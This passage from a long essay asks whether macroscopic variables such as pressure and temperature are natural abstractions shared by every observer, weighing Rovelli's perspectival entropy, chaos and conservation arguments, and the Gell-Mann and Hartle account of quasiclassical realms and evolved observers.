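If all 10 balls in a subset are on the right, the subset has one possible arrangement and the other 10 balls have 2¹⁰, which gives 1,024 microstates, or 10 bits of entropy. If 5 balls in the subset are on the right, there are 252 ways to choose which 5, which gives 252 × 1,024 = 258,048 microstates, or about 18 bits.

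Now suppose balls 1 to 10 start on the right. After the balls have moved around for a while, balls 6 to 10 and 16 to 20 are on the right.

| Subset that the small ball responds to | Start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Balls 1–10 | 10 on the right, 10 bits | 5 on the right, 18 bits |
| Balls 1–5 and 11–15 | 5 on the right, 18 bits | 0 on the right, 10 bits |
| All 20 balls | 10 on the right, 17.5 bits | 10 on the right, 17.5 bits |

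All three rows describe the same history, but entropy rises relative to the first small ball, falls relative to the second and stays the same relative to the third. If something like the second small ball could have memories, it would presumably remember what we call the later state and regard it as the past.

The starting arrangement was ordinary. At any typical moment about half the balls are on the right, and we gave those the numbers 1 to 10. With so few balls, all ten would be back on the right about once in every thousand times we looked. If there were as many balls as there are molecules in a liter of air, that would effectively never happen, and the entropy would rise and stay high.

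Rovelli conjectures that any sufficiently complex system likewise has some subsystem that interacts with the rest through variables whose entropy increases in one direction of time. He also gives a quantum version, in which, for any state of the universe, the universe can be split into two parts so that the entropy of each part starts at zero.

### A detector for every list

The model supports the reply in one respect. Which large balls attract a given small ball is a physical fact, as objective as the mass of the balls, and doesn't depend on any choice by the small ball. So Rovelli has a good answer to anyone who thinks a coarse-graining has to be a human convention.

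But the model contains a small ball for *every* subset. Critics of natural abstractions ask what makes pressure better than an arbitrary grouping of microstates. If the answer is that a physical system interacts with the gas through pressure, then the number of balls on the right among 1 to 5 and 11 to 15 is just as good, because a physical system also interacts with the box through that number. This answer justifies every coarse-graining in the model, when it was supposed to pick out only a few.

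The second subset in the table resembles a gerrymandered electoral district, whose boundaries someone drew after looking at how people vote. I picked it by

 looking at where the balls would end up. A defender may also object that the model breaks premise 2 of the reply, because the small balls respond directly to large balls all over the box, whereas real influences are local.

A lottery machine gets around that objection. Put 20 numbered balls in a transparent drum, point a camera at it, and connect the camera to a chip that counts how many of balls 1 to 5 and 11 to 15 are on the right. The chip controls the brightness of a lamp in the next room. Every step is an ordinary local interaction, and for a person who has only the lamp to go by, the gerrymandered count is the whole of S. (If the camera is part of the observer, S is much larger, so the result also depends on where the observer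 begins.)

The defender would exclude very few coarse-grainings by requiring that a good one obey the second law. Schindler (2020) reviews a general theory of entropy relative to a coarse-graining in *Basics of observational entropy*. In a closed system, the entropy for a typical coarse-graining rises toward a maximum and then stays near it for a long time. The exceptions are special cases, such as coarse-grainings by a conserved quantity, whose entropy stays constant.

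Jaynes has a more promising condition. He guarantees a working second law only for sets of variables with reproducible connections between them, such as the ideal gas law. Pressure, volume and temperature have such connections, and the gerrymandered count has no obvious connections of that kind to other variables. But this condition depends on how the variables behave together rather than on how observers are coupled to them, so it would favor pressure even if observers were not physical systems.

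### Why would we belong to a special subsystem?

Rovelli raises a version of this problem. He grants that he has only shifted the mystery from a strange microstate to a strange subsystem, but he thinks this is progress, since it is easier to explain why the earth rotates than why the whole cosmos would.

In the example of the small balls, a subsystem has to be very unusual to start with low entropy. Of the 184,756 subsets of exactly ten balls, only two, the ten balls on the right and the ten on the left, start with an entropy of 10 bits. In 82 percent of the subsets, four, five or six balls start on the right, and the entropy is already at least 17.7 bits. Relative to most couplings, then, the box starts close to equilibrium and time has no noticeable direction.

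Rovelli uses what he calls mild anthropic reasoning to explain why we are among the exceptions. This reasoning starts from the conditions observers need to exist. Life, memory and the growth of knowledge require entropy to increase, so belonging to a subsystem where it does should surprise us no more than living on a planet with liquid water.

That may be a fair answer about time, but it does little to show that natural abstractions don't depend on observer choices. The two exceptional subsets in the box, balls 1 to 10 and balls 11 to 20, both start at 10 bits and rise to 18, so creatures coupled to either one would have the same past and the same future. But the subsets share no balls, and a creature that knew the count for one would learn nothing about the count for the other. Requiring observers to live in time therefore doesn't give them the same variables.

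Rovelli later looked for a physical reason why our subsystem might be special. In *Pre-big-bang black-hole remnants and past low entropy*, Rovelli and Vidotto (2018) admit that the 2015 paper had left this unclear. They consider a universe that contracted before the big bang, in which dark matter consists of the remnants of black holes from the earlier phase. Such remnants can be tiny on the outside and enormous on the inside, and they estimate that less than one part in 10⁵² of the volume of space lay outside the remnants at the bounce. In this scenario, we come from that small region, so our position is unusual. But they call the scenario incomplete because they have not worked out how being outside the remnants would determine a coarse-graining.

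One of two more relevant objections to the 2015 argument comes from the philosopher David Albert, who pointed out that real interactions are less arbitrary than those in the model because nature has only a few fundamental forces. His point also limits the lottery machine example. The camera can single out ball 11 because someone painted a number on it, but nitrogen molecules carry no numbers, and no known force acts only on an arbitrary list of them.

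Rovelli replied that a few forces can open up innumerable channels. Human vision relies on electromagnetism alone, but our eyes pick out just three variables from an endless variety of light waves. A radio picks out one narrow band. These examples show that the same force can couple different systems to different variables. But the tea next to a radio cools whichever station the radio receives, and neither example shows that the variety extends to anything like the second small ball.

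The physicist James Hartle objected that our interactions pick up averages of conserved quantities, such as energy, over regions of space and time. He asked whether these hydrodynamic variables are varied enough for Rovelli's purpose. Rovelli answered that they carry a great deal of information, and that the division into regions of spacetime may itself emerge from something deeper. The first part of his answer is weak, because variables can carry a great deal of information without including one whose entropy runs backward.

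Rovelli needs a huge range of possible couplings, so that some of them will give an ordinary universe a direction in time, but the defender of natural abstractions needs a small range, so that different observers will end up with the same variables. A defender who uses Rovelli's account of macroscopic variables in the embedded-observer reply therefore has to side with Albert and Hartle about which couplings exist. Rovelli would probably object, since he replied to the suggestion that our usual variables are the natural ones, "Too often 'natural' is just what we are used to."

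### Is relative the same as subjective?

Rovelli compares the low entropy of the past to the daily rotation of the sky. The earth spins, so the sky really does turn relative to someone standing on the earth, whatever that person believes. In the same way, a coarse-graining could be relative to an observer without being the observer's choice.

The comparison with relativity is fair but limited. Relativity has a single structure, four-dimensional spacetime, from which one can recover every observer's point of view, and other kinds of dependence on an observer may lack such a structure. Okon and Sudarsky (2013), in *On the Consistency of the Consistent Histories Approach to Quantum Mechanics*, make this point about a theory that assigns probabilities to whole histories of a quantum universe. The theory allows many sets of histories, and two of them can give incompatible accounts of the same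 past. One of its proponents had compared this to relativity, where observers can disagree about which of two events came first. Okon and Sudarsky answer that the histories theory has no counterpart to spacetime, only a collection of separate accounts and a rule against combining them.

In classical physics, all coarse-grainings share a single underlying structure. Schindler explains that there is a unique finest coarse-graining, in which each microstate is its own class, and every other coarse-graining merges some of these classes. Anyone who knows where all 20 balls are can fill in every row of the table, and the rows never contradict each other.

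Quantum theory has no unique finest coarse-graining. We can sort an electron's states by its spin along a vertical axis or a horizontal one, and neither sorting refines the other. The quantum state gives the probabilities for both measurements, so it provides a kind of common structure. But it doesn't by itself determine which set of histories describes what actually happened, which is what Okon and Sudarsky wanted to know.

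Even in the classical case, the analogy supports the defender's case less than it seems to. A passenger who knows the train's speed can convert any velocity measured from the seat into one measured from the track, but a count for one set of small balls can't be converted into a count for another. If the count for balls 1 to 10 is 10, the count for balls 1 to 5 and 11 to 15 could be anything from 5 to 10.

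No informative question about the box can always be answered from the first count alone and also from the second alone. Let a be the first count and b the second, and suppose some yes-or-no question could always be answered from either one. When b is 5, the answer is fixed, say as yes. Every value of a from 0 to 10 can occur together with b = 5, so the answer must be yes for every value of a, and the question carries no information. In the terms of the strict redundancy condition, the only latent that one can recover from each count separately is a constant.

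Relativity also has quantities on which all observers agree, such as the speed of light. The coarse-grainings of the box have only the microstate in common, which is what an abstraction is supposed to replace. So a common structure makes each observer's summary objective, but it doesn't give them a shared summary.

### Agents, causes and coarse-graining

Philosophers have had a similar debate about causation. We think of causes as coming before their effects, although the fundamental laws of physics don't distinguish the two directions of time. Some philosophers conclude that causation is perspectival, meaning it depends on the point of view of creatures who act. Later work has tried to define such creatures in purely physical terms.

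Milburn and Shrapnel (2020), in *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism*, describe a minimal agent as a localized system with sensors, actuators, a memory and a learning component. A source of low-entropy energy keeps it out of equilibrium. In their example, the agent fires particles at a hill. Fast particles go over the top and never return, while slow ones roll back. The agent is rewarded for each particle that returns, so it learns to fire slow ones. Its records now contain a causal relation between what it does and what it senses. An outsider without access to those records would find only a source that has begun to send less heat to the far side of the hill.

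A fair test of the embedded-observer reply could use this definition because it doesn't mention the abstractions in dispute. But it requires only that the agent have sensors for some finite set of physical quantities. The paper's examples include pressure and temperature, but the definition doesn't single them out.

Energy use adds a constraint. In *How causation is rooted into thermodynamics* (2022), Rovelli argues that any agent that makes choices must turn free energy into heat, so its sense of past and future has to follow the increase of entropy. But if his earlier argument is right, the increase of entropy depends on how the agent interacts with the world. This circular dependence can have a solution, as Wentworth's pairs of equations can, but the table of small balls suggests that it could have more than one.

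In *Reflections on the asymmetry of causation* (2023), the philosopher Jenann Ismael tries to narrow down the solutions. She first shows how easy it is to reverse the direction of time mathematically. She takes all the microstates in an ordinary macrostate, follows them for a hundred years, reverses all the motions, and calls the resulting set a new macrostate. By a theorem of classical mechanics, this set has the same volume as the original, but the dynamics has drawn it out into extremely fine threads. A detector for it would need to register the motions of individual molecules with extreme precision, which premise 2 of the reply rules out for any realistic observer.

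Ismael thinks purely formal coarse-grainings like this are irrelevant, and that we should ask which points of view a physical agent inside the world could have. She distinguishes "glib" perspectivalism, on which a feature is only an artifact of the lenses we look through, from "thoughtful" perspectivalism, on which the lenses reveal patterns that are really there. She thinks we have the lenses we do because macroscopic patterns are the ones creatures can use to gather information and act on it.

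This position is more attractive to the defender than Rovelli's because it gives a reason to prefer some couplings to others. But Ismael grants that, from the microscopic level, the usual coarse-graining has no special status. She also leaves Rovelli's challenge open in a note. A subsystem of our world might be coupled to macroscopic properties whose entropy changes in the opposite direction, or further constraints on coarse-graining might make such a subsystem physically impossible.

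## How far do chaos, conservation laws and locality narrow the options for every observer?

Ismael allows that further constraints might rule out Rovelli's contrary subsystem. If they do, they would apply to every observer, and an observer's particular body or instruments would matter much less. One such constraint is chaos, which Wentworth relied on in his answer to Soto about the single gas particle.

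### Ten collisions

Suppose a player shoots a billiard ball along a row of other balls, but the aim is off by a small angle Δθ. If the ball rolls a distance L before it hits the next one, it arrives off center by about LΔθ. The collision then sends the next ball off course by an angle of about LΔθ/2R, where R is the radius of a ball. Each collision therefore multiplies the error by L/2R.

Air molecules travel about 70 nanometers between collisions and are about 0.4 nanometers across, so for them the factor is between one and two hundred. Call it 100. Someone who knew a molecule's direction to within 10⁻²⁰ radians would be off by 10⁻¹⁸ after one collision, by 10⁻¹⁶ after two, and after ten by

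10⁻²⁰ × 100¹⁰ = 1.

One radian is 57 degrees, so by then the forecast is worthless. Each molecule collides about seven billion times a second, so the forecast fails in less than two billionths of a second. Better instruments barely help, because two more correct decimal places extend the forecast by only one collision. A forecast for a full second would need about 14 billion decimal places.

The collisions preserve all the information, but after enough of them, the molecule's direction depends on digits that nobody knows, far down the decimal expansions of the initial positions and velocities.

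Quantum mechanics prevents even a creature with much finer senses from escaping this limit. By the uncertainty principle, fixing a nitrogen molecule's direction to within 10⁻²⁰ radians would leave its sideways position uncertain by at least 240,000 kilometers, more than half the distance to the moon. So no physical observer could have followed the molecule through those ten collisions. Premise 2 of the embedded-observer reply is only that interactions have limited precision, which could be read as a claim about particular senses and instruments, but the uncertainty principle sets the same limit for every observer.

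### What chaos leaves behind

Errors in conserved quantities do not grow in this way, so a one percent error in the total energy of an isolated gas is still one percent tomorrow. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth argues that after a short time, the best available forecast uses only the energy E, the particle count N and the volume V, whether the observer is a human, an alien or a superintelligence.

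We can write this as

P(X | Y, E, N, V) ≈ P(X | E, N, V),

where X is any fact about the gas once it has settled, and Y is anything a physical observer could have learned beforehand. This is a stronger position than the one Wentworth accepted from Soto, in which an observer with different receptors might have different summary statistics. An observer's senses now affect only how much it knows about E, N and V, and no sense organ can add a fourth quantity to the list. Even the gerrymandered count from the lottery drum drops out. The number of balls 1 to 5 and 11 to 15 that are on the right now won't help anyone predict the drum an hour from now.

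Soto's observer, who cares about just one molecule, can use temperature to estimate how fast the molecule will be moving. Nitrogen molecules average about 470 meters per second at 20 °C and about 660 at 300 °C. Nothing helps the observer predict the tenth most significant bit of the molecule's position, which is the exception that Wentworth granted. The observer doesn't end up with a rival abstraction in either case, because it uses some function of the same three quantities or uses nothing.

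I think this argument succeeds for a gas in a bottle. How far it extends to other systems depends on how thoroughly they scramble everything except their conserved quantities. For example, when identical balls collide on a narrow frictionless track, they swap velocities, so the list of velocities never changes, and a thousand balls have a thousand conserved numbers. Wentworth agrees that the length of the summary is an empirical question. A summary that removed only ten million variables from a mole of them (about 6 × 10²³) would be useless.

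Most of the world is also not a sealed system at equilibrium. Knowing the total energy, mass and volume of the atmosphere isn't enough for anyone to predict whether it will rain.

### Closed equations

Physicists describe weather, and fluids generally, by dividing space into small cells and tracking how much of each conserved quantity each cell contains. *The quasiclassical realms of this quantum universe* (Hartle, 2008) explains why this works. Isolated systems move toward equilibrium, and conserved quantities are the last to reach it. A few collisions even out a lopsided distribution of molecular speeds within a cell, but extra energy has to travel elsewhere because it can't disappear. In still air, the speeds within a cell settle in about a nanosecond, while heat takes roughly five seconds to spread one centimeter and 14 hours to spread one meter.

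Each cell therefore reaches a local equilibrium long before the whole fluid does. For any conserved density ρ, in one dimension,

∂ρ/∂t = −∂j/∂x,

where j is the flow. In words, the amount in a cell changes only through what crosses its boundary. This equation alone predicts nothing, because the flow could depend on every molecule in the cell. But a cell in local equilibrium has only five free numbers, which are its temperature, the three components of its velocity, and its chemical potential (a measure of how readily particles leave it). Hartle's model also has five densities, one for energy, three for momentum and one for particle number. The densities determine the five free numbers, which determine the flows, which determine how the densities change. The equations have closed, meaning that they predict the densities from the densities. If conditions also vary gradually from place to place,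 the result is the Navier–Stokes equations, Wentworth's own example of abstractions independent of any observer.

Most variables don't behave like this. For example, the number of molecules in a cell that are moving faster than 600 meters per second changes with every collision, in ways that depend on exactly which molecules collide. After a nanosecond it has settled to the value set by the temperature, so there is no reason to track it separately.

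The physicist Jess Riedel, commenting on the critique by Chan, Lang and Jenner, thought Wentworth had rightly traced the importance of temperature and momentum to conservation but had left out their predictability, which is often considered the most important practical feature of such variables. The remaining variables are usually as random as the conserved quantities allow, so a simulation can ignore them.

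This derivation doesn't rely on any observer's senses, but it does need more than the laws of motion. Hartle assumes the second law when he says that cells quickly reach local equilibrium, and he traces that law to a special initial state of the universe. A defender of natural abstractions should prefer Hartle's account to Rovelli's, because all observers share the same initial state but may have different couplings.

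Conservation also does not give a complete list of variables. The number of molecules of *any* permanent kind is conserved. About one oxygen atom in 500 is the heavy isotope oxygen-18, and its density in air obeys its own diffusion equation. The same would be true of an arbitrary list of molecules if each one carried a label. The absence of labels on identical molecules, not conservation, keeps arbitrary lists out of fluid dynamics, which is Albert's point about forces again. Heavy oxygen is a real counterpart to Jaynes's second kind of argon. An engineer designing a fan can ignore it and still have a closed set of equations, but climate scientists use its proportion in old ice to estimate temperatures hundreds of thousands of years ago.

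### Neighbors and distance

The densities are defined on cells of space, so the argument assumes that the world is already divided into places. Riedel's own research runs into the problem of variables that the three critics raised. When a quantum measurement has two possible results, the wavefunction of the laboratory and its surroundings develops one component, or branch, for each result. Physicists would like a definition that identifies these branches without specifying in advance which variables matter. In *Classical Branch Structure from Spatial Redundancy in a Many-Body Wavefunction*, Riedel (2016) complains that most intuition comes from toy models with "arbitrarily preferred degrees of freedom", and he assumes only the structure that comes with spatial locality.

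He states the rule behind this approach in his comment on the critique. The branches should stay the same however someone redescribes the contents of each patch of space, but they may change if the new description mixes patches. The same rule applies to the coin in three rooms.

Locality could also supply a notion of distance. If things directly influence only their neighbors, we can define the distance between two things as the smallest number of direct interactions that connect them. Suppose springs join five balls in a row, and somebody mixes up their names. You could recover the order by tapping one ball and watching which of the others moved first.

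But physicists often describe such a chain by its normal modes, the patterns in which the whole chain vibrates at one frequency. If the springs are perfect, the modes don't influence each other, so by our definition every mode is infinitely far from every other. Interactions determine distances only between variables that someone has already chosen. The defender can answer that real springs are imperfect. The modes then affect each other in complicated ways, while each ball still responds only to its neighbors. A rule that selects the description with the fewest direct interactions would pick the balls without referring to any observer. I find this reply fairly convincing for balls and springs, but it's harder to say whether such a rule could also separate an observer from its surroundings.

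Locality still doesn't determine how big a patch should be. Riedel (2025), in *Wavefunction branches demand a definition!*, treats a fact as objective when many observers could learn it from separate places, which resembles the redundancy condition for a natural latent. Under fairly mild assumptions, a wavefunction splits in exactly one way into components in which all such facts have definite values. One of those assumptions is that the records of these facts aren't too "delicate", and the obvious ways of making that precise require choosing a length scale. The rival definitions he reviews have related problems. Weingarten's gives a unique split but contains a free parameter with units of volume, and Taylor and McCulloch's allows several incompatible splits of the same wavefunction.

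Hartle proposes a way to fix the size of the cells in a quasiclassical realm, a set of coarse-grained histories of a quantum universe that follow classical laws to a good approximation. The cells must be large enough to suppress quantum interference between alternative histories and to average out noise, but small enough to reach local equilibrium. He takes the smallest cells that meet these requirements and concludes that the resulting variables are "not a matter of our choice".

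Somebody has to decide how much interference is too much, but that choice seems minor. In the simplest models interference decays exponentially, so reducing it a thousandfold takes only about seven times the characteristic decoherence time.

A more serious problem is that nobody has shown that the answer is unique. Hartle and Gell-Mann (2021), in *A Measure of Classicality*, propose to score a set of histories by

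Σ = K − ∑ p log p + ∑ p log N,

where lower is better. K is the length of the shortest computer program that describes the set with its probabilities, p is the probability of each coarse-grained history, and N is the number of finer histories it lumps together. A good set is therefore simple, nearly deterministic and detailed. But they point out an absurd set that also gets a very low score. It asks at every moment only whether the universe is in its actual quantum state, and the answer is always yes. They expect that a requirement connected with locality would exclude such cases. Whether our quasiclassical realm would then be essentially the only one is a question they leave open, and they allow that others might use different variables.

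### The coarsest partition that predicts itself

In the discussion after Riedel's comment, another participant quoted a definition that gives the observer an explicit role. It comes from *What Is a Macrostate?* (Shalizi and Moore, 2003), which argues that macrostates are both objective and subjective.

Their definition uses the idea of a Markov process, in which knowing the past doesn't improve predictions of the future once you know the present. A ball rolling at constant speed is not Markovian if you record only its position, because you need an earlier position to tell which way it is going. If you also record its velocity, you no longer need the earlier position.

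Shalizi and Moore start with whatever the observer can measure, which groups the microstates into classes. If past readings would improve the predictions, the classes are too coarse and the observer should refine them. If two classes lead to the same future readings, the observer can merge them. Formally, two histories of readings h and h′ belong to the same state when

P(future | h) = P(future | h′).

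In Soto's terms, this grouping gives the shortest summary f(s₁) of everything an observer has registered that still predicts everything it will register. Any other grouping that predicts the readings equally well adds needless distinctions.

In the abstract, they call the result the "unique maximal partition" that is both consistent with our observations and Markovian, but in the introduction they call it the "unique coarsest" refinement. The second wording is clearer. "Maximal" can't mean finest, because the finest partition, which gives every microstate its own class, always satisfies both conditions and so would always be the result.

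An observer might need to refine when describing a magnet, because its response to a magnetic field depends on which fields it was exposed to earlier. Anyone who also measures the magnet's current magnetization can ignore that history. Merging is appropriate in some liquid crystals, whose rod-shaped molecules are the same either way up, so a record of which end was pointing up would be random.

The Markov condition is a fact about the dynamics. Consistency with our observations depends on the observer, and Shalizi and Moore call this condition subjective. It depends on the observer in two ways, because the starting variables reflect both what observers can measure and what they want to predict.

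Suppose that each ball in the lottery drum has a 10 percent chance of switching sides every second, independently of the others. A person in the next room sees only the lamp, which shows the gerrymandered count. If that count is 8, the expected count a second later is 8 − 0.8 + 0.2 = 7.4, and earlier readings wouldn't improve the forecast. The count is therefore consistent with this person's observations and Markovian, and no coarser grouping would do as well. A person whose lamp shows the count for balls 1 to 10 gets a different macrostate by the same method. Once the lamp is in place, the dynamics alone determines a unique macrostate, but as Shalizi and Moore point out, nature doesn't favor any particular choice of what to observe.

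They also propose comparing variables by the fraction of a variable's information that bears on its own future. For a cubic centimeter of argon, they calculate 0.87 for the internal energy in steps of a millisecond, and 0.5 for the complete microstate in steps of a nanosecond. This is a reason to prefer energy to the microstate, but it doesn't exclude the gerrymandered count, which would also score close to 1 if the lamp updated often enough.

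Shalizi and Moore want the coarsest description that still predicts what the observer measures, whereas Hartle wants the finest one that still behaves classically. For a river, Hartle's rule gives densities in tiny cells. Shalizi and Moore's rule gives the same densities to someone who measures them, but perhaps only a few totals to someone who measures totals. They think this flexibility is an advantage, because both levels of description work and physicists would have to use just one if macrostates were purely objective.

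### Time, temperature and markets

Which data help an observer predict a system also depends on how far ahead the observer looks. Data about individual molecules can be useful for the first fraction of a nanosecond, but after that only the conserved quantities are. Shalizi and Moore consider a liter of gas at a standard temperature whose pressure and energy are measured once a year. Those readings have no predictive value, so the best partition puts every microstate into a single class. Energy doesn't help here because the surroundings hold the temperature fixed, and a yearly reading records only brief fluctuations. They also mention glass, which is brittle under a sudden stress and effectively liquid under a sufficiently slow one. Two observers living at very different speeds could disagree about whether glass is a solid and both be right for their own time scales.

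The defender can treat time as a scale, just like distance, but this gives up on a single list of abstractions for all observers.

Even at one scale, the right variables can change with conditions. Riedel gives the examples of a cooling universe and of winter turning to spring. Describing a pond takes variables for its density and flow, and once it freezes, also variables for the orientation of the ice crystals. He says that physicists usually can't easily deduce such variables from the basic equations, and that choosing them takes human expertise in each case. This is only weak evidence that the variables depend on humans, because a problem can be hard and still have one correct answer.

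Temperature is useful nearly everywhere. Shalizi and Moore admit that they can't explain why and that, as far as they know, nobody can. Conservation of energy is probably part of the explanation. Almost any two objects can exchange energy, and if they do so long enough without interference, they reach the same temperature. An observer who learns about temperature from soup can therefore also use it to describe stars.

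Stock markets have no comparable law. The Dow Jones Industrial Average weights companies by share price, while the S&P 500 weights them by total market value, and the two indexes sometimes move in opposite directions on the same day. Physics gives no reason to prefer either index. *Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems* (2014) takes an openly "utilitarian approach" to this kind of problem, quantifying the practical benefit of a compressed description and then looking for the compression that maximizes it. This is a sensible way to build a model, but the modeler has to define the benefit, so the choice of description still depends on what the modeler wants to know.

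Wentworth accepts that chaos doesn't produce every human abstraction. He relies on a more general result, which he calls the Telephone Theorem: any information that travels a long way through time or space must be approximately conserved. The conservation need not come from a symmetry of physics. His example is the typical genome of a tree species, which one can estimate from almost any moderately large sample of the trees. The genome persists because cells copy and repair their DNA.

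That extends the argument to many things outside physics, including some that people maintain. The balance in a bank account can stay the same for years because banks keep careful records and courts enforce them. An alien who wanted to predict what the account holder could buy would have to track that balance, whatever senses it had. In that respect the balance doesn't depend on the observer's choices, although it does depend on those of the people being observed.

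## Can evolution explain why observers use these variables without assuming them?

Conservation laws explain why some variables are good for making predictions, but not why observers use them. Natural selection is the obvious explanation. A frog can catch a fly by tracking its position, but would starve if its eyes responded instead to some scrambled function of every molecule in the pond.

Murray Gell-Mann and James Hartle proposed a harder version of this explanation as part of a quantum theory of the whole universe, and physicists have argued about it since 1989. In that theory, the frog, the fly and the pond appear only in some descriptions of the universe, and critics doubt that evolution can explain why we use one of those descriptions.

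### Histories that interfere

Textbook quantum mechanics gives the probabilities of measurement results and assumes an observer outside the system. But nothing is outside the universe, and in its early days nobody was there to measure anything. In *Quantum Mechanics in the Light of Quantum Cosmology*, a 1989 conference paper that went online much later, Gell-Mann and Hartle (2018) instead assign probabilities to histories.

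A history is a series of answers to yes-or-no questions, each about a particular time. For example, one question might be whether the earth was in a certain region of space at noon on Monday, and the next whether it was in another region at noon on Tuesday. This history is coarse-grained because it leaves out most times and most variables, and gives ranges instead of exact values.

Let |Ψ⟩ be the quantum state of the universe. For each answer there is a projection P, an operation that keeps the part of the state in which the answer is true and removes the rest. Applying the projections for a history h in order of time leaves that history's branch:

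|h⟩ = Pₙ … P₂P₁|Ψ⟩.

A set of alternative histories decoheres when

D(h, h′) = ⟨h|h′⟩ ≈ 0 for any two different histories h and h′ in the set.

D measures the interference between two histories. Histories have probabilities only if their set decoheres, in which case the probability of each history is the squared length of its branch, p(h) = ⟨h|h⟩.

The standard example is an electron that can reach a screen through an upper slit or a lower slit. Suppose that at one dark spot on the screen, the upper route contributes an amplitude of 0.1 and the lower route −0.1. Probabilities are squares of amplitudes, so with only one slit open the electron would arrive there 1 percent of the time. With both open, one would expect 2 percent. But quantum mechanics adds the amplitudes before squaring them, which gives zero. In terms of the formula, D is 0.1 × (−0.1) = −0.01, and

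p(upper or lower) = 0.01 + 0.01 + 2D = 0.

The two routes therefore can't each have a probability of 1 percent, since those would have to add up to 2 percent. If the electron leaves a record of its route, for example by deflecting a photon one way or the other, the branches no longer overlap. D is then zero, and the electron does arrive 2 percent of the time.

Large objects leave such records constantly. In a simple model that Hartle describes, two positions of an object stop interfering after a time of roughly ħ²/(2MγkTΔ²). Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, M the mass of the object, γ the rate at which friction slows it, k Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature of the surroundings, and Δ the distance between the positions. For a speck of dust with a mass of 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms at room temperature, with positions a thousandth of a millimeter apart and friction that takes about a second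 to slow it, the formula gives about 10⁻²¹ seconds.

Decoherence can happen without an observer. For example, when a uranium nucleus decays deep underground, it leaves a track in the surrounding mica, and the possible directions of that track decohere whether or not anyone digs up the mica.

### Too many good descriptions

Hartle calls each decoherent set of histories a realm. Decoherence rules out many sets but leaves an enormous number of realms. Many pairs of realms are incompatible, meaning no finer realm contains both.

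Incompatible realms can imply contradictory facts. Suppose a particle is in one of three boxes, A, B or C, with equal amplitudes, and a later experiment gives a result to which A and B each contribute an amplitude of 1/3 and C contributes −1/3. One set of histories distinguishes only whether the particle was in A. The amplitudes for B and C cancel, so the result was possible only if the particle was in A, and this set implies that it was certainly there. Another set distinguishes only whether the particle was in B. Now the amplitudes for A and C cancel, so this set implies that the particle was certainly in B. Both sets decohere exactly. A set that distinguishes all three boxes would expose the contradiction, but it doesn't decohere, so its histories can't be assigned probabilities.

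Gell-Mann and Hartle also show how to make new realms from old ones by applying the same rotation of the universe's space of states to every projection in a realm. If the rotation leaves |Ψ⟩ unchanged, all the overlaps stay the same, so the new set decoheres just as well and its histories have exactly the same probabilities. There are very many such rotations because only one direction in a vast space has to stay fixed. But if the old projections were about the positions of planets, the new ones will generally be about very complicated mixtures of every field at every place in the universe. This is the quantum counterpart of permuting microstates, which made every even split of a four-state world as useful as every other.

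Dowker and Kent argue in *On the Consistent Histories Approach to Quantum Mechanics* that when Hartle says dinosaurs roamed the earth, he can only mean that dinosaurs appear in one of the realms that fit today's fossils. Other realms fit the same fossils but do not include dinosaurs. So the choice of variables now affects what the events were, as well as which summary of them is most useful.

### Evolving to exploit a realm

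We nevertheless describe the world almost entirely in quasiclassical terms, as objects with fairly definite positions that mostly obey classical laws. Gell-Mann and Hartle tried to explain this without adding a new physical law that singles out one realm.

The evolutionary explanation starts with an observer inside the theory, described as an information gathering and utilizing system (IGUS). *What are the Realities?* (Hartle, 2021) defines an IGUS as a roughly localized part of the universe that acquires information about its surroundings, uses regularities in that information to build and update a simplified model called a schema, and acts on the model's predictions. Hartle's examples include people, bacteria, cockroaches, self-driving cars and thermostats. He also describes a robot that photographs the top card of a stack at regular intervals, keeps the last four pictures, and uses them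 to predict what comes next.

According to the evolutionary argument, an IGUS relies on prediction, and it can predict only variables that decohere, because only decoherent histories have probabilities. Every realm meets this requirement. But the IGUS's schema must also be small, so it needs variables that behave regularly enough for such a schema to capture, as quasiclassical variables do. Creatures that predict well are more likely to survive, so creatures evolve to sense and use quasiclassical variables.

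Gell-Mann and Hartle considered saying that an IGUS "chooses" its realm, but preferred to say that it "evolves to exploit" a realm, because observers then have no special role in the laws of physics. This is close to the embedded-observer reply, but adds an explanation of why observers have the senses they do.

*A Brief Historical Perspective on the Consistent Histories Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2021) presents the argument as an answer to a puzzle raised by the physicist Wojciech Zurek. Quantum mechanics does not single out any realm, but IGUSes prefer some realms because only some are useful to them.

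In his 2008 essay on quasiclassical realms, Hartle put more weight on the point that quasiclassical variables describe us. Our eyes, neurons and notebooks are patterns in those variables, so we are part of the quasiclassical realm and were never in a position to compare it with others. *Why Our Universe is Comprehensible* (2016) adds that asking why we focus on this realm implicitly puts us outside the universe, deciding what to look at, and that there is no historical evidence that anyone made such a choice. *Quantum Buzzwords* (2020) restates the evolutionary explanation in terms of an animal's oldest needs, which are to get food, avoid being eaten and reproduce.

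This rules out an observer who chooses among realms, but it also makes the explanation less ambitious. If a creature consists of quasiclassical patterns, it is no surprise that its senses register such patterns. We would still like to know whether any creatures consist of other kinds of patterns.

In *Quantum Cosmology*, a list of problems for the 21st century, Hartle calls the evolutionary account a "plausible conjecture" for IGUSes that quasiclassical variables can describe. Testing it would require calculating the probabilities of alternative evolutionary histories from the initial state of the universe, which he thought nobody was likely to manage early in the century. Completely different realms might also contain IGUSes that make predictions using variables we would find meaningless. Hartle couldn't even state the question of whether they do precisely, because nobody had a definition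 of an IGUS that would apply in every realm.

The second question in his 2008 essay is more relevant to natural abstractions. He asks whether creatures elsewhere in our own quasiclassical realm could have senses that register substantially different variables from ours. He suggests that meeting extraterrestrials might settle it.

The first step may also have a gap. In a note to the 1989 paper, Gell-Mann and Hartle report the physicist William Unruh's suggestion that some complex adaptive systems might function in a highly quantum-mechanical way and not use prediction. They reply only that such systems would be very different from anything we know. The gap matters little for the argument about abstractions, because a system that never predicts anything has no use for a predictive summary.

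### Which projections are the frog?

Dowker and Kent accept that an IGUS is a useful idea. They object to what Gell-Mann and Hartle want it to explain.

The theory contains only a state, laws of motion and projections. To find a frog in a set of histories, one has to choose certain projections and say they describe it. These projections should stay roughly the same from one moment to the next, and the correlations between them should look like sensing, processing and behavior. Dowker and Kent say that would be good enough for a rough description of an interesting class of objects.

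But suppose a realm has been quasiclassical until noon today, and a frog has evolved in it. One can generally continue the realm past noon in infinitely many ways that all decohere, and in most of them the variables abruptly stop being quasiclassical. The frog's ancestry explains why its eyes suit the world before noon, but it gives no reason to prefer any of the continuations. So evolution can't explain why the world goes on looking classical.

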